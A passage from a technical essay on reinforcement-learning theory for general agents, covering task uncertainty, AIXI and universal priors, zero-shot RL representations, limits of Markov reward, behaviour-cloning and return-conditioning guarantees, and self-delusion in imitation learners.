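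where p_i is the probability of task i and V_i^π is the policy's value in it. The task is a hidden variable, and the agent can learn about it from its rewards. Suppose the agent stays in the same task for ten rounds. The Bayes-optimal plan is to try A first, continue with A if it pays, and switch to B if it doesn't. This earns 10 points in Task 1 and 9 in Task 2, or 9.7 on average. Choosing C every time earns only 6, and the agent learns nothing, because C pays the same in both tasks.

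As with histories, the Bellman equation holds again once the state includes the agent's current probability for each task. With few tasks and rounds, a computer can solve the equation exactly by working backwards from the last round. Larger problems need approximations such as posterior sampling, in which the agent draws a task from its current probabilities and acts optimally for that task.

Which choice is best also depends on the task distribution. In the one-round problem, A is best only if Task 1 has a probability above 0.6, and C is best between 0.4 and 0.6. Developers of general agents rarely know these probabilities. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) defines its objective as the best average over test rewards, but the distribution of those rewards is unknown during training.

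Minimax regret needs no probabilities. It selects the policy that minimises

$$\max_i \big(V_i^{*} - V_i^{\pi}\big)$$

Subtracting the best achievable value V_i* prevents a task that every policy fails from determining the worst case and making all policies look equally bad. If there are finitely many tasks and they differ only in their rewards, finding the best fixed policy is a linear program over state-action visits, which can be solved efficiently when the states fit in a table. Robust MDPs apply similar worst-case reasoning to uncertain transition probabilities.

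The minimax choice also changes when the agent can learn from experience. Over ten rounds, always choosing C gives 4 points of regret. Tossing a coin between A and B in the first round, then choosing based on the evidence, gives half a point of regret on average in either task.

However, minimax regret is very sensitive to which tasks are on the list. Suppose the one-round problem has a third task in which A gives a reward of 1 and the other actions give 0. C's largest regret rises to 1, and the best policy is now a coin toss between A and B, with a worst-case regret of 0.5. This holds even if the third task has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring.

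### Weighting tasks by simplicity

Legg and Hutter proposed a general source for the missing probabilities. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they score a policy across every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of environment μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference machine. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more. A chess computer scores very low because it does well only at chess, which has a small weight.

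The policy with the highest score is AIXI, a theoretical agent that is Bayes-optimal for these weights. No program can compute K, so neither the score nor AIXI is computable. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that AIXI is not even limit computable, meaning no algorithm can reach its actions through successive guesses that eventually stop changing. A version within ε of the optimum is limit computable. The score is unsuitable for testing real agents directly, so *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) develops a practical substitute.

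The choice of reference machine is a deeper problem, because it can change which action is best. If the shortest programs for Tasks 1 and 2 have 10 and 12 bits, the weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, and A is the best action. On a machine where the lengths are swapped, B is best. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an AIXI built for one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another. They also showed that for any computable policy, including one that does nothing, there is a machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

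Their proof uses a "dogmatic prior". For any computable policy π, there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows π but never gives reward again after the agent deviates. With suitable prior weights, the agent assigns this environment a probability of 0.91. The expected value of deviating is then at most 0.09 of the maximum reward, so the agent follows π as long as it expects more than 0.1 of the maximum from doing so. The agent can't learn from experience that its belief is wrong, because this environment and the normal one produce the same observations until it deviates.

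Leike and Hutter point out that other Bayesian agents have the same weakness if the prior can be arbitrary. In a slot-machine problem, for example, the agent can get stuck on any arm with a nonzero expected reward. Bayes-optimal policies do converge to optimal behaviour in ergodic MDPs, where no mistake is permanent, if the agent's planning horizon grows without limit.

Pareto optimality avoids the need for weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one. In the example above, A, B and C are all Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal if the class includes all computable environments, because wherever two policies first differ, some environment rewards one of them forever and the other never.

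The strongest criterion that survives their analysis is weak asymptotic optimality, which requires the average shortfall from the best achievable value to tend to zero. A known algorithm achieves this, but it has to take exploratory actions that it predicts will very likely be extremely damaging or dangerous. An agent can also satisfy the criterion by entering a trap where every policy does badly, because its shortfall there is zero. For a robot or a software agent with real access, I would not call either behaviour optimal in any useful sense.

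### Successor features and forward-backward representations

Researchers have obtained more usable results by fixing the environment and letting only the reward vary. Zero-shot RL aims to train an agent without the task's reward so that, once given a reward, it can produce a good policy with no further learning or planning. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) note in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* that this is trivial if practicality doesn't matter, because one could list every reward function to some precision and learn an optimal policy for each. With ten reward levels in each of 1,000 states, that would be 10^1,000 policies.

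A better method separates what a policy does from what its actions are worth. Starting from Low, a cleaning robot that always recharges spends 6.21 discounted hours cleaning and 3.79 recharging, while one that always limps on spends all 10 limping. Multiplying these hours by an owner's rewards and adding the results gives the value of each policy without retraining the robot. If a third owner sets rewards of 1 for cleaning, 0.3 for recharging and 0.7 for limping on, always recharging is worth 7.34 and always limping on is worth 7, so recharging is optimal.

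The table of discounted visits is called the successor representation. In a large environment, successor features replace it. Each state gets a vector of d features, φ(s), and the agent learns ψ, the discounted sum of future features, under a family of policies π_z. Each π_z is the optimal policy for the reward φ(s)·z. When a new reward arrives, the agent fits it as a weighted sum of the features and runs the policy whose z equals those weights. Touati and colleagues state that this policy is optimal if the family satisfies its defining equations exactly and the reward is a weighted sum of the features.

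Someone still has to choose the features. Forward-backward representations learn them from the environment's dynamics, by approximating discounted visits as a product:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)^{\top} B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

Here F summarises where policy π_z leads from a state and action, B summarises each state as a destination, and ρ is the distribution of states in the data. For a reward r, the agent computes z as the average of r(s)B(s) over the data, then takes the action that maximises F(s,a,z)·z. If the equation holds exactly, the resulting policy is optimal for r, whatever reward function r is.

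The theorem guarantees optimality in all tasks only if the equation holds exactly, which requires infinitely many dimensions in continuous state spaces. Touati and colleagues explain that with d dimensions, both methods are exactly optimal only for a d-dimensional family of rewards. In an environment with 1,000 states, 50 features would cover a 50-dimensional subspace of the 1,000-dimensional space of rewards. The theorem also assumes a solution that training has to find with neural networks and Bellman-type updates, so the convergence problems described in the previous section apply here too.

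In tests on 13 simulated control tasks with good training data, forward-backward representations reached 85% of the score of ordinary RL trained on the same data with the task's reward. This is encouraging for a method that does not see the rewards in training, but the result is empirical and covers only those environments.

When the features have limited dimensions, the developer must again choose which rewards matter most. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) makes this choice explicit by training the features to maximise average performance under a prior over rewards. Some priors produce unexpectedly narrow features. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) considers objectives that are not sums of rewards, such as spreading visits evenly. In one example, the optimal policy acts uniformly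 at random, and the standard method may fail to find it.

All these guarantees hold within one environment. They cover a new reward in the same kitchen, but a different kitchen changes the transition probabilities, and therefore M.

### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

So far every task has been a reward function. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked whether a reward that depends only on the current state, action and next state can express everything a designer might want. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, and for each definition they found tasks that no such reward can express.

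One example has two states with two actions each, and the designer accepts any policy that uses different actions in the two states. If a reward makes both acceptable policies optimal, both actions must be optimal in each state. A policy that uses the same action in both states is then also optimal, even though the designer doesn't accept it.

"Always move in the same direction" is a more natural case. On a grid where the state is only the robot's position, no Markov reward makes the four constant-direction policies better than all others. Adding the previous direction to the state would solve this problem. In general, though, if rewards depend on history, we again have to deal with an enormous number of histories.

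Abel and colleagues also gave a polynomial-time algorithm for finite environments that finds a suitable reward if one exists and reports when none does. They then sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and in nearly every setting some sets could not be expressed by a reward. Expressible sets became rarer as the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

For a generalist agent, their result about several environments matters most. A task may be expressible in each environment even though no single reward expresses it in all of them. A designer who doesn't know where the agent will operate may therefore be unable to write one correct reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) adds exact conditions for when such rewards can express three classes of task: tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve attitudes to risk, and "modal" tasks,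 which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

### What low regret across many tasks requires

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proved that if an agent achieves low regret across a wide range of conditions, its policy must contain an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model specifies which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities, so it can be used to predict the effects of an intervention.

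A simple case illustrates the proof. An agent earns a point for taking an umbrella on a wet day or sunglasses on a dry one. We don't know how often it rains, but we can tell the agent that we will force rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. An optimal agent switches to the umbrella when the total chance of rain passes one half. If it switches at q = 0.375, the natural chance of rain, x, must satisfy 0.375 + 0.625x = 0.5, which gives x = 0.2. Richens and Everitt use many such switching points to recover both the causal graph and its probabilities.

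The theorem covers agents with regret of at most δ under all mixtures of local interventions, which change a variable by a fixed rule that does not depend on the other variables. The recovered model is exact at δ = 0, and for small δ its error grows in proportion to δ. The proof assumes that some shift changes the best decision, and it excludes a negligible set of finely tuned environments. It also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its reward, such as the weather. This excludes ordinary MDPs, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to them.

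Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related theorem for agents whose actions do change the environment. The agent receives a goal made of up to n sub-goals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. Its policy then determines every transition probability P with an error of at most

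$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals, such as the battery running down at most 40 times in 100 attempts or more than 40 times. Its choice indicates which goal is more achievable, and varying the threshold of 40 narrows down the probability that the battery runs down. At δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the bound guarantees an estimate within 0.075 of a transition probability of 0.5. For a transition with probability 0.001, the error can be 0.0047, almost five times the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet the standard while missing rare events, including rare accidents.

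The assumptions are again strong. The environment must be finite, fully observed and unchanging, and every state must be reachable from every other, which rules out irreversible changes such as breaking a glass. Goals with several steps are also essential. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is optimal only for immediate outcomes, its policy may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

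Their experiments suggest that the regret condition is stricter than necessary. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful bound. The average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents mastered longer goals.

"World model" here means only that someone with access to the policy can calculate the transition probabilities. The agent may not use them for planning. I think the conclusion is also partly built into the premise, since an agent that correctly compares enough pairs of outcomes has already supplied most of the information about their probabilities. The theorem still rules out a general agent that reliably reaches long-term goals without encoding how its environment works.

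The two theorems assume a capable agent and derive what its policy must contain. They do not show that any training method produces such an agent. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not identify. For example, without further assumptions, records of two correlated variables generally fit either direction of causation, no matter how many there are.

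## What does training by imitation or return prediction guarantee?

Developers usually pretrain a decision-making policy by supervised learning, which needs only recorded behaviour. One method, behaviour cloning, copies the recorded actions. Another trains a return-conditioned policy to predict the action from the situation and the total reward that followed, and the user then specifies a high total. Neither method uses Bellman updates, so neither needs Bellman completeness. Their guarantees mostly compare the policy's performance with the demonstrator's or with the return the user specified.

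### How small errors compound

*Foundation Models for Decision Making* (Yang, Nachum et al., 2023) defines the cloning loss as the average of −log π(a|s) over the recorded state-action pairs. A low loss means the policy gives high probability to the demonstrator's actions in the states the demonstrator visited. In use, however, the policy must act in the states its own actions lead to.

Suppose a car earns 1 point for each of H steps that it stays on the road. Its cloned policy makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the states the demonstrator visits. In the worst case, a single mistake takes the car off the road, the demonstrations don't show how to get back, and the car earns nothing more.

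1. The chance that the first mistake happens at step t is at most ε.
2. That mistake costs the points for step t and every later step, which is H − t + 1 points.
3. Adding up ε(H − t + 1) over all the steps gives εH(H + 1)/2.

The loss can therefore be of order εH², or εT² in papers that write T for the number of steps. It is only of order εH if each mistake costs a limited amount and the policy is still right with probability 1 − ε in the states that its mistakes lead to. At ε = 0.001, the difference is large for long tasks:

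| Steps | Points lost if each mistake costs 1 point | Most points lost if one mistake ends the run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 5.05 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 500.5 |

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, attribute the quadratic bound to Ross and Bagnell, who showed in 2010 that a three-state task can reach it. The DAgger algorithm avoids this bound by letting the learner act and asking an expert for the right action in every state the learner reaches. The loss is then of order μεH, where μ is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over afterwards. DAgger can't be used with a corpus of old recordings, because the people who made them are no longer available to answer.

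### Counting bad runs instead of bad steps

Foster and colleagues proved that plain cloning often does much better than the quadratic bound suggests. Their learner minimises the log loss, as developers do when they train language models to predict the next token. Suppose the expert is deterministic and belongs to the policy class Π. With n demonstrations, the learner's expected total reward then falls short of the expert's by at most

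$$\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. R is the largest total reward that a run can earn. If the logarithm is 100 and there are 10,000 demonstrations, the loss is at most 8% of R, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand. For a task that simply succeeds or fails, R is 1 and the length of the task drops out completely. For the car, R equals H, so the bound grows in proportion to H.

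The proof bounds the probability p that the learner disagrees with the expert at least once in a run. The learner loses at most R in such a run and nothing in any other, so its expected loss is at most Rp. Both policies follow the same path until they first disagree, so p is the same whichever one chooses the actions. The expert's demonstrations therefore provide direct evidence about p, and minimising the log loss makes p shrink in proportion to 1/n.

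This is consistent with the older bound, which takes the error rate per step as given. If mistakes occur at rate ε and never fall in the same run, p is εH. But if the data limit p to 1% in a task with 1,000 steps, mistakes that never share a run can occur at most once per 100,000 steps on average. The rate per step can be higher only if some runs contain several mistakes, and together those mistakes can't lose more than the run's total reward.

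The guarantee depends heavily on the size of the policy class. For the billion-parameter network described earlier, guaranteeing a loss below 1% of R would take about 9 trillion demonstrations. Counting every setting of the parameters is a crude measure of size, however, and Foster and colleagues also give a bound for log-linear policies that depends on the number of features. The policy must also share its parameters across time steps, as a transformer does, because with separate parameters for each step, ln|Π| grows with H and the quadratic dependence on H returns.

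If the expert is stochastic, the error shrinks only as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If every step can earn a reward, the learner may need on the order of H² demonstrations, even if it can query the expert. The stochastic case is probably closer to pretraining, because the people behind a large corpus don't all act alike in the same situation. Some of them also knew things that the policy cannot observe, which can cause a separate problem called self-delusion.

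Realisability also matters, because the factor of H can return if even the best policy in the class errs at some rate per step. Foster and colleagues avoid this factor under a stricter condition, that some policy in the class produces nearly the same distribution of whole runs as the expert.

Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. They kept the expert's total reward fixed and lengthened the runs from 50 to 500 steps. The gap between learner and expert did not grow significantly for a simulated walking robot or the Atari game BeamRider, but it did grow for a small transformer that had to close sequences of brackets. They attribute this growth to the expert's policy becoming more complex, which ln|Π| would reflect.

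### Exponential errors with continuous actions

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that cloning continuous actions, such as steering angles or motor torques, can fail badly even in systems that look easy to control. The systems are exponentially stable, meaning that the effect of a disturbance dies away exponentially, both with no control and under the expert's control. The expert is smooth and deterministic.

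In one family of such problems, some learner can make its error on the demonstrations small. But any learner that returns a smooth, deterministic policy will face at least one problem in the family where its error in use is about 1.05^H times larger, up to constants and a ceiling, where H is the number of steps. That factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

A pair of small systems at the centre of the proof shows how this happens. The state consists of two numbers, x and y, and the controls are u and v. With one choice of the proof's parameter, the next state is

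$$\text{System 1:}\quad x' = 1.5x + 0.75y + u, \qquad y' = -0.75x + v$$

$$\text{System 2:}\quad x' = -0.875x + 0.75y + u, \qquad y' = v$$

Both systems settle to zero if left alone. In System 1, x would grow by half at every step if y stayed at zero, but y pushes it back.

The expert brings either system to zero in a single step. It sets u = −1.5x − 0.75y and v = 0.75x in System 1, and u = 0.875x − 0.75y and v = 0 in System 2. However, every demonstration near zero has x = 0, so the expert sets u = −0.75y and v = 0 in both systems. The demonstrations are identical, so the learner can't tell which system it is in.

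Near zero, a smooth policy that copies these demonstrations must have roughly the form u = ax − 0.75y, where the demonstrations don't determine the coefficient a. The −0.75y term cancels the effect of y on x. In System 1, that effect had kept x under control. Each step now multiplies x by 1.5 + a in System 1 and by a − 0.875 in System 2. An error in x shrinks only if a is between −2.5 and −0.5 in System 1, and between −0.125 and 1.875 in System 2, so no value of a works for both.

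The best compromise is a = −0.3125, which multiplies the size of the error by 1.1875 per step in either system. An error of 0.0001 exceeds 0.5 after 50 steps. In the full construction, some runs start in another region, where the learner has to estimate a complicated function. Small errors in that estimate push x away from zero. Doing nothing near zero would be safe in both systems, but it would not match the demonstrations.

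The lower bound applies to any method that learns only from the demonstrations, including offline RL that knows the costs, as long as the resulting policy is smooth and either deterministic or randomised by the same noise in every state. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that if the uncontrolled system may be unstable, errors can grow as 2^H for every kind of policy, provided the state has enough dimensions.

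### What reconciles the two results

The bound of Foster and colleagues is useful only if the learner can match the expert's actions exactly in most runs. It can do this when the actions are discrete, such as tokens or button presses. With continuous actions, steering at 12.001 degrees instead of 12 counts as a disagreement. Simchowitz and colleagues give a simple class of smooth functions for which the learner's average error can shrink as 1/n while its chance of an exact match stays at zero. Then p is 1, and the horizon-free argument shows only that the loss is at most R, which is true of any policy.

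Rounding continuous actions into tokens makes exact matches possible again, but the rounding error remains and can also compound exponentially.

For continuous actions, the guarantee depends on how the system responds to small errors under the *learner's* control. Suppose that under this control, disturbances shrink by 10% per step from the start. Suppose also that the policy's actions change no faster than the state does, and the cost at each step changes no faster than the state and action do. By a lemma in the same paper, the extra cost is then at most 30 times the total action error on the demonstrations, however long the run is. This may be why cloning worked for the walking robot, whose actions are continuous. But stability under the expert's control doesn't imply stability under the learner's, and the learner cannot check whether its own control is stable without knowing the dynamics.

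### Action chunking and noisy demonstrations

In action chunking, the policy predicts several actions at once and carries them all out before observing the state again. In a stable system, this can be safer than correcting course at every step, because the learner's corrections make the error grow, while the system's own stability reduces it between observations. Suppose a disturbance can double in size at first but then shrinks by 10% per step. If the planned actions don't change, after seven steps the disturbance is certain to be smaller than it was at the start. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) shows that sufficiently long chunks guarantee stable behaviour if the system is stable without feedback. A robot balancing a pole does not meet that condition, because the pole falls if the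 robot stops reacting to it.

Simchowitz and colleagues tested several methods on the difficult system from their proof. As training went on, the policy learned by plain cloning performed worse when run on the system, even though its error on held-out demonstrations fell. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random values, did better. Executing its actions in chunks of four or eight helped further and prevented exponential growth in error. Random actions beat all the learned policies because the system was stable enough to absorb them. Random actions would be useless in most real tasks, so this result is a reason for caution about the test system as well as about cloning.

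A perfect expert never makes the errors that a learner needs to see corrected. Noisy data collection therefore disturbs the demonstrator's actions on purpose, so that the recordings also include corrections. In the example above, one demonstration that starts at x = 0.1 and y = 0 is enough to distinguish the two systems, because the expert sets u to −0.15 in System 1 and to 0.0875 in System 2. Zhang and colleagues explain that noise provides examples in the directions where errors are most likely to compound.

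Simchowitz and colleagues proved a matching guarantee for plain behaviour cloning. If the expert's states are spread smoothly in every direction and the expert keeps the system stable, the deployed policy's error is at most proportional to H times the training error, plus a term for the poorly covered edges of the data. This holds even if the system is unstable without control, but the training error must be small.

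A policy that remembers the past could also avoid this problem by comparing x before and after an action, working out which system it is in, and choosing the right correction. Many foundation agents take their history as input, so the lower bound for smooth, memoryless policies doesn't cover them. But in the example, cloning would not train them to make this comparison, because x is always zero in the demonstrations near zero.

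### Asking for a high return

Even perfect cloning only reproduces the demonstrator. Return conditioning is an attempt to do better than the average recording. The policy learns the probability of each action given the state s and the total reward g that followed it. If β is the policy that produced the data, Bayes' rule gives the result of training with unlimited data:

$$\pi_g(a \mid s) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g \mid s,a)}{P_\beta(g \mid s)}$$

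Return-conditioned training makes an action more likely if the requested return followed it more often than average. Decision Transformer, a well-known example, conditions on the whole history as well as the return.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, proved a guarantee for this method under three conditions:

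- **Return coverage.** From every starting state, the data policy achieves the requested return with probability at least α.
- **Near-determinism.** For every state and action, the reward and next state are the usual ones except with probability at most ε.
- **Consistency.** After each reward, the user lowers the request by the amount already received.

If each step earns between 0 and 1, the policy's expected return falls short of the requested return by at most

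$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

With ten steps, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points. If only one run in a hundred achieves the requested return, the bound rises to 10.2, which is more than the ten points available. In a deterministic environment ε is zero, so the policy earns exactly the return the user requests, provided some runs in the data achieved that return. The policy is therefore optimal if the user requests the best achievable return, but the user has to know what that return is.

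The method can fail when outcomes are random, because the data do not separate good decisions from good luck. In one of the paper's examples, the agent makes a single choice. With ε = 0.1, the good action earns 1 point with probability 0.9, and the bad action earns 1 point with probability 0.1. The data policy chose the good action 10% of the time. Of all the recorded choices, 9% were good actions that earned the point (0.1 × 0.9), and 9% were bad actions that earned it (0.9 × 0.1). A policy conditioned on a return of 1 therefore picks the good action half the time and earns 0.5 points on average, whereas always picking the good action would earn 0.9.

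More data would not help, since the calculation already assumes unlimited data. Asking for a return of 0, the only other return in the data, does worse. Asking for 1 does improve on the data policy, which earns 0.18, but the result depends on how often the data policy chose the good action. If it had done so only 1% of the time, asking for 1 would select that action about 8% of the time. In either case, averaging each action's rewards would identify the better one.

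### Combining parts of different runs

Return conditioning can also fail in deterministic environments. Suppose one group of recordings starts in room A. Half of them go to a dead end, and half go to room C, where they take the wrong door and earn nothing. Another group starts in room B, goes to C, takes the correct door and earns 1 point. The best plan from A is to go to C and take the correct door. No single recording contains this plan, but each of its two steps appears in some recording. Combining steps from different recordings is called stitching.

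Dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes value iteration, can do this. It learns from the second group that C is worth 1 point, and then that going from A to C leads to something worth 1 point. It uses individual transitions, which can come from different runs.

A return-conditioned policy chooses actions based on the total reward requested for the whole run. No recorded run from A earned 1 point, so the policy has no data for a request of 1 there. If the user requests 0, the policy goes to C half the time. It has received no reward when it reaches C, so the request is still 0 and it takes the wrong door. Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out that conditioning on the full history can make this worse. Every recorded run that went from A to C then took the wrong door, so even changing the request to 1 at C would not help such a policy.

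Using the full history as the state causes a similar problem for dynamic programming, because "C after A" and "C after B" become different states. A table of values would have no entry for the right door after A. A network may treat the two histories as similar, but no theorem here guarantees that it does.

Another example in the paper requires an enormous amount of data. The agent first makes a good or a bad opening move, then earns rewards until it first misses a rewarded action. After the good opening, a rewarded action earns 1 point per step, but the data policy takes it only 10% of the time. After the bad opening, a rewarded action earns half a point, and the data policy takes it 50% of the time.

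Earning 3 points takes three successes after the good opening and six after the bad one. The probabilities are proportional to 0.1³ and 0.5⁶, so this total is about 16 times as likely after the bad opening. Asking for 3 points therefore makes the policy favour the bad opening. The user has to ask for more than H/2 points, which only the good opening can achieve. The probability that a recorded run earns that much is at most 10^(−H/2), so the learner needs on the order of 10^(H/2) runs, or ten billion when H = 20 steps. Dynamic programming needs only enough examples of each transition, and even the rarer rewarded action appears in a tenth of the attempts.

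Return conditioning has a simpler requirement for its function class, which only has to fit the recorded actions well. But the part of its error bound that comes from limited data shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

### How the methods compared in experiments

Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared two return-conditioned methods, Decision Transformer and a simpler network called RvS, with two forms of behaviour cloning and two methods based on dynamic programming. In one test, a point moved around a plane, and the training data came from a random walk. When a ring of negative rewards surrounded the goal, nearly every run that reached the goal lost more reward in the ring than it gained at the goal, and the return-conditioned methods did not achieve a positive return. They did well when the reward increased smoothly towards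 the goal, although IQL, one of the dynamic programming methods, did better.

They also tested stitching directly. When most of the recorded behaviour led towards useful states, RvS did almost as well as dynamic programming, but Decision Transformer failed. After they added runs that led away from the goal, RvS failed too. This suggests that RvS had succeeded by following the most common behaviour until it reached states where the data pointed to the goal.

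On standard benchmarks, dynamic programming usually performed best, with the largest advantage in mazes that required stitching. The return-conditioned methods did well at manipulating a pen with a simulated hand, using only 25 human demonstrations, while TD3+BC, the other dynamic programming method, was highly unstable. Dynamic programming recovered with 5,000 demonstrations from a trained expert. These comparisons used three random seeds per method and networks that are small by current standards, so the rankings may not hold for large pretrained models, although the single-choice example doesn't depend on network size.

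### Conditioning on the advantage

Conditioning the policy on each action's advantage instead of the total reward removes the problem of luck. In the single-choice example, the data policy's average reward is 0.18, so the good action has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.18 = 0.72 and the bad one has −0.08. A policy conditioned on a positive advantage always picks the good action, even if the data rarely contain it.

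This can also allow stitching. Suppose half the recorded visits to room C end at the right door, so C has a value of half a point under the data policy. Going from A to C instead of the dead end then has a positive advantage, and so does taking the right door from C. If the advantages are exact, a policy that takes only such actions meets the classical condition for policy improvement, so its return can't be lower than the data policy's.

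But the learner has to estimate the advantages first. The returns of individual runs are not enough, because every run from A earned nothing. The learner has to combine all the visits to C into one value estimate, which in a large environment means fitting a value function to data with limited coverage.

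## Can a pretrained policy learn a new task correctly from its own experience?

Many foundation agents take their history as input, so they could in principle learn a new task while doing it. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model adapts to its input while its weights stay the same. When the history consists of actions and rewards, they call it in-context reinforcement learning.

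The method works only if the model infers correctly from its history. A policy trained to predict an expert's behaviour may fail to do so because it can treat its own guesses as evidence about the task.

### The prize and the frog

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, use two boxes to demonstrate the problem. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

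The model predicts the expert well. Before the expert acts, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, it predicts a prize with probability 1, and it is right every time. The trouble starts when the model has to choose a box itself:

1. It has no information about the prize, so it picks each box with probability 1/2. Suppose it picks box 1.
2. This choice becomes part of its history. In every recording where the expert opened box 1, the prize was there, so the model infers that the prize is in box 1.
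3. It predicts a prize with probability 1. If it had picked box 2, it would have been just as certain.

The correct probability is 1/2, because the model chose at random, so its choice provides no information about the prize, unlike the expert's, which depended on where the prize was. More recordings or a larger network would not help, because the model already fits the recordings perfectly.

Here the only harm is a wrong prediction. In a longer task, the model goes on to act on its false belief. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays 1 point with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. Their expert knows the best arm but is a bit erratic, choosing it 60% of the time and each other arm 10% of the time. Suppose the imitator starts with a belief of 0.2 in each arm and pulls arm 3 once:

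| Result of the pull | Belief that arm 3 is best, if the pull counts as evidence | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| No reward | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Reward | 0.82 | 0.43 |

The imitator becomes more confident that arm 3 is the best even when pulling it gives no reward. The expert is six times as likely to pull an arm when it is the best one, so each pull of arm 3 multiplies the odds that it is the best by six, while the missing reward divides them by three. After ten failures in a row, the imitator would be 99.6% sure that arm 3 is the best.

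In two of the three 20-round runs that Ortega and colleagues published, the deluded imitator settled on a wrong arm. With the corrected calculation, the imitator found the best arm in all three runs and chose it in 14 of the 15 final rounds. Three runs of each kind illustrate the difference but are too few to test it well, though the arithmetic doesn't depend on them.

### Conditioning and intervening

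The correction comes from the theory of causation, which distinguishes between seeing an action and performing one. Conditioning on an action a means updating on the fact that it happened, including whatever it reveals about its causes. Intervening, written do(a), means setting the action from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes. Let θ be the hidden task, such as the position of the prize, and o the observation that follows the action. The two updated beliefs are

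$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The two calculations differ only in the factor P(a|θ), the probability that the expert would choose action a in task θ. The calculation should include this factor when the expert chose the action, but omit it when the model chose the action without knowing θ. The model can then learn only from the effects of its action.

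One cannot tell from the recordings alone which formula is right, because calculating the effect of an intervention requires knowing what causes what. If a host waited until someone picked a box and then put the prize in it, the recordings would look exactly the same as before, but the prize would be in whichever box the model picked.

With the corrected belief, the policy chooses its next action with probability

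$$P(a' \mid do(a), o) = \sum_{\theta} P(a' \mid \theta, a, o)\,P(\theta \mid do(a), o)$$

An easy way to sample from this sum is to draw one task θ from the current beliefs and then act as the expert would in that task. This is Thompson sampling, a bandit algorithm that long predates foundation agents and is the simplest case of the posterior sampling described earlier. It explores because an uncertain agent draws different tasks at different times, and explores less as evidence accumulates. It is not generally Bayes-optimal, because it never plans an action to gain information.

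Ortega and colleagues state that this policy converges to the expert's policy under broad conditions. In the slot-machine example, the imitator would therefore copy the expert's erratic choices too. It would eventually earn 0.55 points per round, compared with 0.35 for random pulls and 0.75 for always pulling the best arm.

They also argue that return conditioning can cause the same delusion. The user picks the requested return, but the model treats it as an outcome that occurred, and so as evidence about the task.

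### When the error is small

The delusion arises only if a hidden factor influenced the expert. If the model can see where the prize is, conditioning and intervening give the same prediction, because the action adds no information about it. Ortega and colleagues add that observations are often rich enough in practice to identify the task, so they expect many domains to be largely unaffected. In the slot-machine example, if the best arm always paid and the others never did, a single failed pull would rule out an arm under either formula.

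The risk is greater when the observations are ambiguous and the agent can't gather more. Language is one example, because a text seldom includes all of the writer's intentions and private knowledge. A model's own words return to its input alongside the user's, and a plain next-token predictor treats both alike. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that guesses cheeseburgers are on the menu and keeps returning to that guess after the customer corrects it. They also warn that a model retrained on a web corpus full of its own output would only confirm its biases.

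### Training with factual and counterfactual signals

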